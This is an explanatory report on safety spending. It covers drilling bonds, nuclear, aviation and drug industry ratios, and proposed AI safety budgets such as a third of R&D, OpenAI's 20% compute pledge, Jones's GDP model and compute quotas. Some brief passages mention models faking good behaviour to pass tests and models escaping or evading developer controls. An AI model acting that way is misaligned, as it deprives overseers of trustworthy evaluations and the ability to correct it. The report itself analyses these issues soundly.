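A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond that the state could claim if the producer failed to clean up. The firms that sold the bonds charged riskier producers more (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). From March 2002, producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timetable to separate the law's effects from those of oil prices and other events.

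About 10% of producers left the industry in a normal year. In the year the rule took effect, that share rose by 5–7 percentage points, with most of the increase among small firms. Boomhower estimates that abandoned wells per lease then fell by 65%, and violations of water-protection rules by about 24%. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so they can't show which producers improved.

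These are large effects for a purely financial rule that set no requirements for how to drill. Safety improved partly because small producers pumped less, some of the worst closed, and most of their lost output moved to larger firms with better records. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that producers spent much more on safety.

Bonds work only if they are large enough. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared bonds in 13 states with the average cost of plugging abandoned wells and found that they fell short in 11. Companies also look for ways to avoid such duties, and *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes a legal "arms race" between operators and regulators over who pays to restore land.

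### Why the results differ

The four studies test different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether financial pressure harms safety. Rose measured what happens when a firm has less money, as did Cohn and Wardlaw. Hausman examined a change that made reliable operation more profitable, at plants that earned large operating profits and could afford repairs. The Texas study examined a law that made it more expensive for firms to harm other people. A nuclear company with good cash flow and a small airline close to bankruptcy can therefore respond to competition in opposite ways, and both responses fit the theory.

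Regulatory oversight also varied in strength. The NRC could close any reactor, and the FAA probably inspected large airlines more closely than small ones. So the results for large airlines and nuclear plants describe firms that couldn't cut safety spending very far even if they wanted to.

All four studies measure accidents, injuries or violations, not what firms spent on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally don't track this spending. They found one estimate from the drilling company Patterson-UTI, which put its spending on training and safety improvements at $150 million between 2001 and 2010, or 7% of its total income. The studies can show which incentives make firms safer, but any conclusion about spending is an inference.

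### How far each incentive explains spending

Self-interest probably explains most spending to prevent failures that are frequent and that the firm pays for itself. Aircraft software is the clearest example. The earlier estimates imply that between a third and two-thirds of the checking would happen without any safety regulation, because software that doesn't work is hard to sell. Refineries also need maintenance to keep producing, though BP's cuts show that a firm can misjudge how much.

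Regulation explains more of safety spending where failures are rare or customers can't see them. Nuclear owners have capped liability and may never see a severe accident, so out of self-interest they would pay for reliable pumps but not for much containment. Drug companies ran far less rigorous trials before the law required better ones. Regulators are the main reason for the extra engineering, supervision and materials at nuclear plants and for the large trials behind new drugs, which are among the highest safety shares in any industry. Banks are a mixed case, because they hired thousands of compliance staff after new rules and very large fines came at the same time.

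Liability seems to explain less of large firms' spending on preventing catastrophes than any other factor. The law caps it for reactors, bankruptcy limits it for small firms, and the prospect of paying in full didn't stop BP from cutting spending. Yet the Texas bonds quickly changed the behaviour of firms that had expected to pay very little. Liability may therefore explain little of present spending more because firms often escape it than because they respond weakly when they can't.

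## Spending targets proposed for AI developers

When liability and competition give firms too little reason to prevent disasters, someone else has to decide how much they should spend on safety. Since 2023, researchers, an economist and one AI company have proposed figures for AI. Only one of the figures below came with a breakdown of another industry's spending, and that figure doesn't follow from the breakdown.

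### One third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Its authors include several of the best-known researchers in the field. They released the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

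The journal version gives no calculation for the fraction and no figure for what any other industry spends. It cites drugs, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that government oversight can reduce risk, and aviation, medical devices and defence software as fields where companies write safety cases. It argues for more money because few people have worked on many of the problems, so extra research may make progress. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

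The only reason given for setting the target at a third is that this would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if capabilities also get about a third and the rest goes to something else, such as product development. If capabilities got all the remaining money, they would get twice as much as safety.

The target also covers much more than a safety team's budget. Bengio and colleagues include tests for dangerous capabilities, research on how models work internally, and efforts to reduce bias and defend society against AI-enabled attacks. A company would therefore come closer to spending a third by their definition than if it counted only its safety team's budget.

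### The comparison with drug companies

Maximilian Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, made the most detailed comparison with another industry. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* counts 50–90% of drug R&D as safety and quality work, against low single digits for AI developers. It divides the cost of a $1 billion drug roughly as follows:

| Part of the cost | $ million |
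|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 335 |
| Failed candidates | 330 |
| Laboratory and animal work | 225 |
| Process development and manufacturing | 100 |

Schons counts trials, animal studies, failed candidates and about two-thirds of the manufacturing cost, which pays for strict quality standards, as safety spending. These items make up 74% of the total, or 40% (about $400 million) if the failed candidates are left out. Companies abandon many candidates because they don't work, not because they are dangerous, so it is a stretch to count all the money spent on them as safety spending. The earlier safety-only estimate was 19–39%.

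The figures for other industries are weaker. Schons calls his look at aviation a "brief investigation" and suggests that testing and quality assurance cost about as much as manufacturing. He also says that developing a new airliner costs more than $10 billion and that testing and certification cost hundreds of millions, which would be only a few percent of the development cost. For AI, he relies on unnamed industry insiders and on an estimate that ChatGPT cost $100 million, with only a trivial amount for safety.

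He then proposes a minimum ratio of 1:10 "(training costs to assurance measures)". He must mean that developers should spend at least a tenth as much on assurance as on training, or 9% of the two combined, because he adds that his ratio falls short of the call for one-third. Read literally, the ratio would require ten dollars of assurance for every dollar of training. The one-tenth figure doesn't follow from the drug figures, since even the bottom of his range for drugs would require a dollar of assurance for every dollar of development.

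The same essay contains a more promising way to set a budget, which is to start from what the developer wants to prove. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with $1 million each could get dangerous help from its model. Testers would need to make about 3,000 attempts at $1 million each without a success, for a total of about $3 billion. If fewer than one in 100 were good enough, they would need about 300 attempts, costing $300 million. A budget equal to a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run would pay for only ten attempts.

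*We have no science of safe AI*, from the European think tank CFG, makes a similar comparison without numbers. It claims that in drugs and nuclear power, investment in safety often exceeds investment in performance. On the estimates above, that is true only under the broadest definitions of safety spending.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured to date for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work, and tied the pledge to the goal of solving the main technical problems within four years, not to any industry's spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the pledge as an early commitment of this kind.

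OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had in 2023, and its total was growing fast, so the pledge was smaller than it sounded. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its computing power had grown at that rate, the whole 20% would have equalled about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The pledge would have been larger if "secured" in the pledge included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

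The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI published no record of how it divided its computing power, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise.

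### Valuing the lives at risk

The economist Charles Jones estimated how much it would be worth paying to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, without considering what other industries spend. American regulators typically value preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which Gilson (2026) puts at about $86,000. If that 1% risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year.

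That calculation leaves out whether the spending would work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds this with a model that he approximates as:

*share of GDP ≈ risk × removable share × value of life − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)*

The removable share is the part of the risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. Effectiveness is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and the years are the time until the danger arrives. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and uses 120 in his example.

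Suppose the risk is 0.5%, half of it can be removed, effectiveness is 0.5 and the danger is ten years away. The first part of the formula is 0.005 × 0.5 × 120, or 30%, and the second is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 20%. The difference means the country should spend about 10% of GDP a year (the exact model gives 8.3%). If the risk were a third of 1%, the two parts would be equal and the best amount to spend would be zero.

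Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. In the main version, the risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million.

| Version | Average best spending (share of GDP) | Runs in which the best amount is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, counting only people alive today | 8.1% | 33.1% |
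| Also counting a future population of the same size | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Main version with a risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% |

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is tiny or when spending would hardly reduce it. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs of the model's main version. According to Gilson, by January 2026 Jones was recommending that the United States spend at least that share, or more than $310 billion a year.

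The most serious objection is that Jones had to assume how well the spending would work, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of research reduces the risk of extinction. His assumptions about the size of the risk are fairly modest by comparison, since he cites an expert survey whose median estimate was 5%.

The 8.1% is also not a spending plan, because it averages the best amounts from runs that each assume the government knows the true inputs. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing them, and the average is generally not the best choice.

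Another objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about the model, pointed out that some charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the value Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following standard government practice, which counts only the country's own citizens. This explains the method, but the objection remains for anyone who cares equally about people in other countries.

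The result also gives no target for an individual company. $310 billion would pay for Anthropic's computing for nearly eight years at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the cost might not be research, because Jones counts slowing AI down as a possible way to reduce the risk. He compares the spending to the 4% of GDP that he estimates Americans gave up to limit Covid-19. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, because a company that pays for safety on its own bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone.

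### Minimum shares of computing power

Some proposals from 2026 set targets for computing power instead of money. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests legally requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research, starting at about 5% and later rising to about 25%. Companies would have to either publish the results and most of the code or donate the computing power to safety non-profits.

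AI Futures Project was concerned about enforcement, so it chose 5%, a figure low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it to make their models more capable. The requirement to publish is meant to discourage this, since a company that did so would be paying for research its competitors could use. But companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less useful.

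The 25% is an example the group came up with in about a week. It would apply alongside a rule that at least 70% of computing power must serve customers, which leaves 5% for improving the models. Safety would then get 25 of the 30 percentage points left for research, or 83%, far more than Bengio and colleagues asked for.

Gan borrowed AI Futures Project's guesses about risk for an economic model and reached the opposite conclusion about timing. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. With 5% of computing power going to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then lets safety take computing power from customers, up to a limit of 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received:

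| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 15% throughout | 58% |
| 26% early on, then 5% | 52% |

Spending early works better in Gan's model because knowledge gained at the start reduces all later risk. AI Futures Project would instead start low, because auditors need time to learn how to enforce the rule. Gan's model can't show that 15% or 26% is the right share, because both figures depend on a limit on customers' losses that Gan chose.

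Any legal minimum requires a reliable way to measure what companies do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them. They think strong safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 5% that AI Futures Project would require at first. Dean and Larsen would also count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so a company's safety share would look lower than it does under the company's own labels.

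Other plans do not set a percentage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would encourage companies to shift resources to safer research or wider use of AI once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitoring their models and accepting independent audits. Gan notes that the accord does not specify an amount of computing power for safety research.

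### What developers spend now

The best figure for 2026 is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing power from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one company for one week and relies on rough labels, and Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training, as IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Together with Schons's figure in the low single digits, the estimate suggests that developers spend between 1% and 10% of R&D on safety, though this range is a judgement.

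Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which could narrow the range.

Whether a developer meets a spending target depends heavily on which target is used. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year: $6 billion on computing for research, $2 billion on computing for customers, $1 billion on research staff and $1 billion on everything else. Of the $6 billion for research computing, $1 billion goes to training its main model.

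| Basis | Safety spending |
|---|---|
| A tenth of training cost (Schons) | $0.1 billion |
| 6% of research computing (Anthropic's estimate for itself) | $0.36 billion |
| 5% of all computing (AI Futures Project, at first) | $0.4 billion |
| 25% of all computing (AI Futures Project, later) | $2 billion |
| A third of R&D (Bengio and colleagues) | $2.3 billion |

A company that used 6% of its research computing for safety would be at more than three times Schons's minimum and just below AI Futures Project's first minimum. Excluding the salaries of its safety staff, it would still spend less than a sixth of what Bengio and colleagues want.

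## Whether industry ratios are a valid benchmark for AI developers

People who propose safety spending targets for AI often point to the drug or nuclear power industries, even when their number comes from somewhere else. The comparison would be useful if the share of spending that older industries devote to safety showed how much a dangerous new technology needs.

### The case for the comparison

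Legislators and regulators decided how much evidence a medicine needs, often after a disaster, and drug companies' spending on trials followed from those decisions. No American law requires the companies to spend a fixed share of R&D on trials. The share they do spend is a rough measure, in money, of the care that society came to demand.

Ratios can also expose neglect. Olson used a rough staffing estimate to argue that AI companies' investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" next to what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Drug developers spend an estimated 19–39% of R&D on safety alone, while Anthropic used about 6% of its R&D computing for safety work in one week of July 2026. The drug developers' share is three to six times as large, or more than ten times if tests of a drug's effectiveness also count as safety spending. Compared with an AI developer that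 spends 2–3%, it is roughly ten times as large even without those tests. These gaps mean little, though, unless both figures count safety spending the same way.

The older industries also show that high safety spending is possible. Drug companies put more than half of their R&D spending into trials and stay in business, partly because every competitor has to run trials too. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each one reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. The drug industry is therefore good evidence that companies can afford safety spending when a rule requires it of all of them, but weaker evidence that one company can afford it before its competitors do the same.

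A single AI developer may have little room to spend more on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, which implies costs of about $17 billion. Extra safety spending equal to 10% of those costs would more than triple the loss unless the company cut something else, such as research on more capable models, a cut that some advocates of a safety spending target would welcome.

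### Which total to divide by

Computing makes up a larger share of an AI developer's costs than any single input does of a drug company's. A hypothetical developer might spend $20 billion a year, including $14 billion on computing. Of that $14 billion, $1 billion goes to safety experiments and monitoring its models. The developer spends another $600 million on safety staff, outside testers and their overheads.

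| Safety spending counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | All costs ($20 billion) | 3% |
| $600 million | Costs without computing ($6 billion) | 10% |
| $1.6 billion, with safety computing | All costs ($20 billion) | 8% |
| $1 billion, safety computing only | All computing ($14 billion) | 7% |

A critic could truthfully report 3% and the company's press office 10%.

The $1 billion is a plausible amount. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate of what its new monitoring costs. If that means 20% on top of the cost of the computing being monitored, monitoring $5 billion of computing would cost $1 billion, none of which would show up in a count of safety staff.

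Computing's share of total costs also changes quickly. Epoch AI estimated that it was 70% of Anthropic's costs in 2025, while the company's filing implies about 53% for the first half of 2026. Some of that drop may come from different accounting, since Epoch AI worked from press reports. If safety staff made up a steady 3% of a company's total costs while computing's share fell by this much, their share of non-computing costs would fall from 10% to about 6%, with no change in the company's safety work.

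This objection is a reason to compare shares of the same total, which is fairly easy. An analyst can compare the share of a developer's staff who work on safety with the share at a nuclear plant (7%, excluding guards). The analyst can also compare the share of R&D spending that goes to safety at a developer and at a drug company, as long as the developer's R&D includes computing.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), starts from a claim that nuclear plants often put at least 20–30% of their capital costs into safety, then applies the midpoint to computing alone. A reactor's capital cost covers wages, steel and concrete, so it is closer to a developer's total costs than to its computing costs. For the invented developer, 25% of computing costs is $3.5 billion and 25% of all costs is $5 billion. The nuclear figure is also less certain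 than the midpoint suggests, because estimates for construction run from 10% to 65% depending on what they count as safety.

### Work that serves two purposes

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also easier to sell. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends $2 billion of its computing budget on such training. Safety's share of its total costs is 8% if none of that counts as safety spending, 13% if half does and 18% if all of it does.

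Drug companies also have trouble separating safety spending from other spending, because one trial tests both safety and effectiveness. Estimates for drugs vary even more widely as a result. Since both industries have this overlap, it doesn't rule out a comparison. An analyst can calculate the ratios for both industries twice, once with the dual-purpose work and once without it, and publish both sets of results.

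But in AI this overlap can be dangerous. A method for controlling models may also help a company build more powerful ones, whereas proving that a heart drug works doesn't make the next heart drug more dangerous. Gan tested how much this matters by comparing a fixed share of computing for safety research with the share a regulator would choose if it already knew how safety research works. When safety research didn't speed up capabilities, the fixed share raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 1.1 percentage points. When it did, the increase was 7–11 points. These numbers come from a scenario built on guesses about risk, but they suggest that the content of the research matters more than the exact percentage.

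### Where the old ratios came from

The share of resources that the nuclear power and drug industries devote to safety grew out of laws, lawsuits and past disasters, not a calculation of the best level. Today's levels therefore reflect waste and neglect as well as care.

American courts don't accept an industry's common practice as proof of adequate care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

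That reasoning leads to a different yardstick, in which spending depends on the expected harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies such a rule to the control of AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from Gordon and Loeb, who showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss:

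*best spending ≤ 0.37 × chance of the loss × size of the loss*

The plant in the earlier liability model fits the rule. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, and the best amount to spend on safety is $35 million. The calculation doesn't use the company's revenue or R&D budget.

The rule can't determine a safety budget for an AI developer because experts disagree too much about the risk. If the hypothetical developer had a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the ceiling would be $1.8 billion, or 9% of its costs. At a 5% chance, it would be $18 billion, or 92%. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than this factor of ten. The rule also sets only an upper limit, and it was derived for break-ins rather than for the loss of control over an AI system.

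Defenders of industry ratios can fairly argue that nobody knows what share of spending should go to safety, and that these ratios are the best available substitute. That is enough to justify asking a developer why it spends so much less than a drug company, but it doesn't show that the drug company's share is right for AI, or even for drugs.

### Whether the money would buy assurance

If a drug company doubles the number of patients in its trials and sees no case of a rare harm, it can halve its upper estimate of how often that harm occurs. AI developers have few tests that reduce uncertainty so dependably when expanded. The National Academies found that existing risk methods are a starting point for machine learning but may not be enough, and called for new standards and testing methods.

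Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) go further in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. They question whether reliable assurance is possible at all for general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure. Its outputs are hard to reproduce, and some models can fake good behaviour to pass a test, whereas an aircraft wing responds to a load in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

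For misuse, at least, more money could buy better evidence. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons notes that developers typically ask teams of three to ten experts to try to get dangerous help from a model, which is far too few to rule out a rare success. He cites Gandalf, an online game whose players have spent more than a million sessions trying to trick a model, as evidence that larger tests are feasible. But people playing a game for fun are a poor substitute for a group with $1 million and a plan to misuse a model.

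Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that the safety methods largely exist and that developers have replaced them with weaker ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, their paper, is mainly about military AI. They argue that nobody can assess safety "in general". Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular rules and have no single test for all vehicles. By the same logic, a model's score on puzzles is not evidence that it can safely help select military targets.

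They also object to how developers have borrowed engineers' vocabulary. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a target already set for a specific use. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the term for something that helps set the target. The older system of integrity levels uses numerical targets. A level 1 safety function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

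If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, a single safety share for a whole company makes little sense. The same model might need hardly any assurance for drafting emails and a great deal for controlling a power station, and whoever wants to use it in the power station should pay for the extra assurance.

Kierans and colleagues describe several positions on how far older safety practices transfer to AI. Some writers think developers can adopt the control structures of hazardous industries with minor changes. Rismani and colleagues tested two hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning projects. The methods found real hazards but remained workable only with continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues side with a third group, which would match each tool to a type of harm, for example by borrowing tools from finance to address deliberate misuse.

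Part of the disagreement is about which dangers are real. Traditional methods work well when someone can specify a system's use, its environment and the ways it might fail. They work less well when the user chooses the purpose, or when the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control before deployment. Khlaaf and Myers West regard much of this second category as speculation that engineers can't verify, so they see little need for new methods. Researchers who take such dangers seriously can't simply use the traditional methods.

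A shortage of good tests is also a reason to fund research to develop them, but most of a drug company's safety spending goes to running trials whose design regulators already accept. Spending on unsuitable tests can even do harm by giving false comfort. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

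### A young industry or an old one

Reactor research around 1970 may be a better comparison for AI than today's nuclear plants, because engineers were still learning how reactors could fail. By one estimate, roughly 15% of spending on that research went to safety, but that share isn't a good model for AI developers because the agency that set it was also promoting reactors.

AI developers also combine an immature science with a very large market. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to figures reported by EconoTimes. A company in that position needs to pay for basic safety research, as the reactor builders did, and for testing and monitoring a product already on sale, as drug companies do, but neither industry's share of spending on safety covers both.

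The right share may also change as the technology develops. In the most detailed schedule that Gan tested with customers bearing the cost, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing and falls to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the model's endpoint. A constant share copied from a mature industry would be too low at the start of that schedule and too high at the end.

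### If the worst case is larger

Schons observes that the worst harm drug developers plan for is about the smallest harm AI experts would call a catastrophe. Drug trials are also meant to protect the people who take the drug, and they don't test whether someone could use it to harm others. He concludes that AI developers should do more than drug companies, so the shares that mature industries spend on safety would be minimums.

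Estimates based on the value of the lives at stake support the same conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if its probability is only 1%, the figure the paper uses to represent the lowest estimates among AI experts. That calculation assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, which no research programme can guarantee.

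A larger worst case justifies more spending, but not proportionally more. In the liability model, raising the possible harm tenfold, from $10 billion to $100 billion, raises the optimal yearly spending only about fourfold, from $35 million to $150 million. This is because each extra precaution achieves less than the one before. If the precautions barely work, optimal spending may not rise at all.

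ptd tries to work out when AI will be as dangerous as nuclear power, so that a nuclear share would apply. The post puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion, and the damage from what it considers the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. It then assumes that danger doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Getting from the hack to Chernobyl takes seven or eight doublings, which would raise the index from 169, the score of the strongest public model at the time of the attack, to about 205.

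The post describes this method as heavily simplified. The doubling rule is a guess, and nothing in the method links the amount of damage to a share of computing. Even if every step were correct, the method would give no reason to think that 25% of computing is enough to prevent an AI disaster as costly as Chernobyl.

### Relabelling

Once a ratio becomes a target, companies have a reason to relabel existing spending as safety instead of doing more safety work. If safety had to make up 25% of the invented developer's costs, the company could count its $2 billion of instruction training as safety and go from 8% to 18%, closing more than half of the gap without running any new experiments.

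Outsiders would struggle to tell how much of a developer's research is about safety. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that leading developers often publish safety work but seldom publish research that improves their best models, so counting publications can overstate safety's share of their research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would hold up under this pressure. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to draw accurately, so they choose to count some harmless work as capabilities research rather than let capabilities research pass as something else. They also ignore activities that use little computing power.

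Their definition is meant for a limit on capabilities research, the approach that Dean and Larsen favour over a safety quota. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with two example disclosures:

| Use of computing | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
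| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety and other research rises from 6% to 37% of research computing, mostly because capabilities research shrinks. If safety and other research had stayed at 4% of all computing, its share of research computing would still have risen to 17%. A company can therefore raise its safety ratio by doing less of the dangerous work, but a target for safety spending alone doesn't require it to do less.

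A limit would also give companies a reason to drop safety projects that might improve their models, because doubtful work counts as capabilities research. Some of those projects could be the most useful ones. Companies would still try to relabel capabilities research as safety work, but they would have to persuade an auditor whose rules decide doubtful cases against them.

### What older industries use besides money

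Regulators in the older industries rarely look at spending ratios. Özcan found that in nuclear energy, aviation, drugs and food, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, developers have to show that their product meets the standard, and inspectors check it before and after it goes on sale. Companies therefore spend as much as they need to meet the standard.

**Risk thresholds** come from a tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West trace to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. In his view, experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let the public and its representatives choose the limit. AI developers currently both measure the risk and choose the limit. Applying a threshold also requires measuring the risk, and nobody can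 yet estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe nearly as confidently as aviation engineers can estimate failure rates.

**Tests before release** require less agreement about numbers. The National Academies recommend moving from investigating accidents to making manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before broad use. Timing matters more for AI than for most products. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models inside the company for long periods, partly to build the next ones, so a test at the point of sale could come too late. The FAA's approach therefore suits AI better than the American car safety regulator's, because the FAA usually gets involved early in the design of a safety system, while the car regulator more often gets involved near the end.

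**Minimum staffing** rules protect against cuts like BP's, which left one operator running three units. US airlines must have at least two pilots on each flight, although one could manage most flights, because the second is needed when the workload jumps or the first makes a mistake. A fixed minimum would be harder to set for AI, since a company can start thousands of AI agents in an afternoon and software does most of the monitoring. Anthropic has proposed publishing a measure of how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in their work, which is closer to the purpose of a staffing rule than a headcount would be.

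**Authority to stop work** may be the most valuable of these, judging by the contrast between NASA and the Navy. In drug trials, an ethics committee must approve the plan before the first patient takes part, and in many trials an independent board also examines the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Schons notes that neither is standard in AI. The National Academies suggest an equivalent of the ethics committee for groups that want to put machine learning into safety-critical systems.

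AI companies still decide for themselves whether to pause training. Constantin reports that by August 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. A pause can cost a developer far more than its safety team does, but no safety ratio would include that cost.

Companies also need a reason to cooperate with these tools. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping developers' liability in return for certified safety practices, modelled on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act. The cap might well attract companies, but it would also reduce what they stand to lose from a disaster, so the scheme depends on how good the inspections behind the certificate are.

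### When a ratio is defensible

A very low share is a good reason to question a developer's spending on safety. A developer that spends 1% of its R&D budget on safety, even on a generous count, should be able to explain why that is enough. It might have a good explanation, such as that its models are far less capable than its competitors'. A high share deserves less weight, since it can result from expensive methods, relabelling other work as safety, or past neglect.

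Ratios also work fairly well for tracking one company over time if the definition stays fixed, an outsider checks the figures, and the company reports staff and computing separately. A sudden fall in both ratios would be worth investigating, particularly just before a major release.

A minimum share can also be a reasonable political bargain. ptd defends the 25% partly by arguing that companies might accept it and that a specific commitment now would make stricter ones easier later. That argument depends on whether the companies would keep the commitment and whether anyone could check, not on the nuclear comparison.

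The evidence doesn't support copying an exact percentage from another industry or ranking developers that count safety spending differently. A regulator also shouldn't accept a spending record in place of test results. If a developer spent a third of its budget on safety and then found that its new model could evade its controls, it still shouldn't release the model.
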